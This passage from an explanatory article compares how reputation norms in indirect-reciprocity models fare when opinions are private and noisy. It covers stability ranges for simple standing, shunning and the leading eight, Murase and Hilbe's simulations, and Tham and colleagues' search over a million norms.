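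Tom is the most dangerous of the harsher judges because he refuses selectively. He treats people who have just helped exactly as the residents do, but he helps only 10% of those who have just refused someone, while residents help about 44% of them. Many residents already dislike these people, so refusing them does little damage to his reputation. Tom gives help 6.3 percentage points less often than a resident and receives it 3.3 points less often, so his payoff is higher than a resident's when b/c is below 1.92. ALLD gives help 81.5 points less often and receives it 56.8 points less often, so its payoff is higher only when b/c is below 1.44.

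### Separating the effects of privacy and of new mutants

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's set of strategies is also incomplete, because it excludes ALLC and ALLD. With 10% of verdicts wrong, ALLC can invade simple standing once b/c exceeds 2.18, while Vera, who refuses to help some people by mistake, can invade only once b/c exceeds 4.38.

Their equations also give the payoffs of mutants with other action rules, so it is possible to change one assumption at a time. Simple standing is stable at these values of b/c:

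| Verdicts that are wrong | Public opinions | Private opinions, other action rules | Private opinions, other assessment rules | Private opinions, both kinds of mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | above 1.04 | 1.06 to 2.01 | 1.13 to 13.7 | 1.13 to 2.01 |
| 10% | above 1.25 | 1.44 to 2.18 | 1.92 to 4.38 | 1.92 to 2.18 |
| 15% | above 1.43 | 1.79 to 2.44 | 2.55 to 4.02 | never |

The last column covers every second-order rival, including mutants who help the bad and refuse the good. Such a mutant behaves like a discriminator who swaps the two labels, and the 16 assessment rules already include that case.

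Making opinions private has the largest effect, because it introduces an upper limit on the benefit. Allowing mutants who judge differently then raises the lower limit. This increase has little effect when 2% of verdicts are wrong, but at 10% it removes about two thirds of the remaining range. At 15%, simple standing passes the usual test over a fair range of benefits but fails the full test throughout that range.

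Shunning has to be tested against both sets of mutants. Under public assessment with 10% errors, it is stable whenever b/c exceeds 1.25. With private opinions, it withstands all other assessment rules only when b/c is between 5.96 and 6.43, and all other action rules only when b/c is between 10.4 and 11.4. These ranges don't overlap, so it cannot withstand both sets. This is because even a discriminator who means to condemn everyone helps 10% of the time by mistake. ALLD avoids even that help, and invades whenever b/c is below 10.4.

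Privacy alone makes stern judging unstable, because ALLD can then invade whatever the size of the benefit. Allowing mutants to judge by any rule does not change this result. Image scoring is unstable in both the public and the private model.

### The leading eight and kinder judges

No comparable test exists for all of the leading eight. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki admit only ALLC and ALLD, so all the changes they find from the public model come from private, noisy opinions. The eight divide into three types according to how they judge donors who help bad recipients:

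| Norms | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when errors are rare | Stability against ALLC and ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | good | good or bad | nearly full | b/c between 1 and 2 |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | a wider range |
| L6, L8 | bad | bad | at most half | L6 never, L8 only if b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, but not the other four, observers who disagree about a recipient can come to disagree about a good donor who helps, as in the continuous model. L2 and L5, unlike L6 and L8, limit the damage because all observers approve when a bad donor helps, whatever they think of the recipient.

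By this test, L2 and L5 are the most robust, because their followers sometimes condemn ALLC mutants for helping bad people. But the test omits rivals who judge more kindly and still refuse to help some people. When Murase and Hilbe included all third-order norms, they found that norms like L1 and L3 readily replace norms like L2 and L5. L1 and L2 share an action rule, as do L3 and L5, and the norms in each pair differ only in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. The wide stable ranges of L2 and L5 may therefore depend on leaving out mutants that differ only in how they judge.

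### Competition among thousands of norms

Murase and Hilbe simulated a population of 50 people who tend to copy those with higher payoffs, rather than testing stability in the usual sense. Occasionally a mutant with a random norm appears, and it takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. To find the chance of each takeover, they simulated reputations in every possible mixture of two norms. This took about 550 million runs of a million games each on a supercomputer.

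Each norm first competed with only ALLC and ALLD. With b = 5 and 1% of judgments wrong, L1, L2 and L7 cooperated well and remained common. L3, or simple standing, cooperated well but was rare. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had found it stable once established, but it cannot easily replace a population of defectors, because a bad defector who refuses to help another bad defector becomes good and then receives help. Under L1, that refusal leaves the defector bad, so defectors among L1's followers get almost nothing.

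When all 2,080 norms competed, average cooperation stayed below 20%, and among the 36 second-order norms it was close to zero. The population, people's information and the error rate were the same as before, so the wider choice of norms caused the change. L1, L2 and L7 could still replace defectors, but ALLC then spread through their populations, either directly or after another cooperative norm had taken over. Many of these steps were almost neutral, so chance decided them. Once ALLC was common, ALLD replaced it.

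Including more norms also helped L3, L4 and L5, which were unsuccessful against ALLC and ALLD alone but were among the more common norms in the full competition. They could not replace defectors themselves, but they could take over from L1, L2 or L7 after one of those norms had replaced the defectors.

This comparison cannot isolate mutants that differ only in assessment, because the added norms also include different action rules. Some steps do involve such mutants. For example, L3, L4 and L7 all use the ordinary discriminator rule, and L3 and L4 can replace L7 by nearly neutral drift.

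Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People played only within their group and usually copied other members, but occasionally someone from another group. With all third-order norms available, cooperation became almost complete over a wide range of benefits and error rates. L1 and a close variant spread most reliably. A few groups of defectors always remained, and they prevented ALLC from taking over everywhere. With only second-order norms, cooperation usually stayed below 50%.

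Norms can therefore fail in a mixed population and succeed in a divided one, with the same rivals and the same private opinions.

### A million norms that also judge recipients

Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues published a much larger search, *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, in August 2026. In their model, observers privately revise their opinions of both the donor and the recipient. Kobe University reports that the team searched more than a million norms and found 61 that are highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. Under all 61, observers reassess recipients.

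One particularly effective rule was "recipient image scoring", under which observers regard anyone who receives help as good and anyone who is refused it as bad. If Alice wrongly dislikes Charlie and then sees Bob help him, she changes her mind, so her mistake does not lead her to refuse Charlie later. The rule brings opinions closer together without any gossip. Tham warns that it could also support bullying, since people would treat someone badly because others do.

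Tham and colleagues' count of 61 is hard to compare with earlier counts. Murase and Hilbe found 2,944 cooperative and stable norms in a model with public assessment where recipients are re-judged, but they tested only mutants with different action rules. Kobe University does not specify which mutants Tham and colleagues included, so their count could be lower because opinions were private, because they included a wider range of mutants, or both.

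The size of the search makes it more likely that the team tested each norm against only a limited set of rivals. A million norms form about a trillion ordered pairs, more than 200,000 times as many as in Murase and Hilbe's simulations. But the team could have greatly reduced the work by discarding uncooperative norms first and testing the rest against every norm. If they tested only against ALLC, ALLD or other action rules, mutants like Tom and Vera might still be able to invade the 61 norms.
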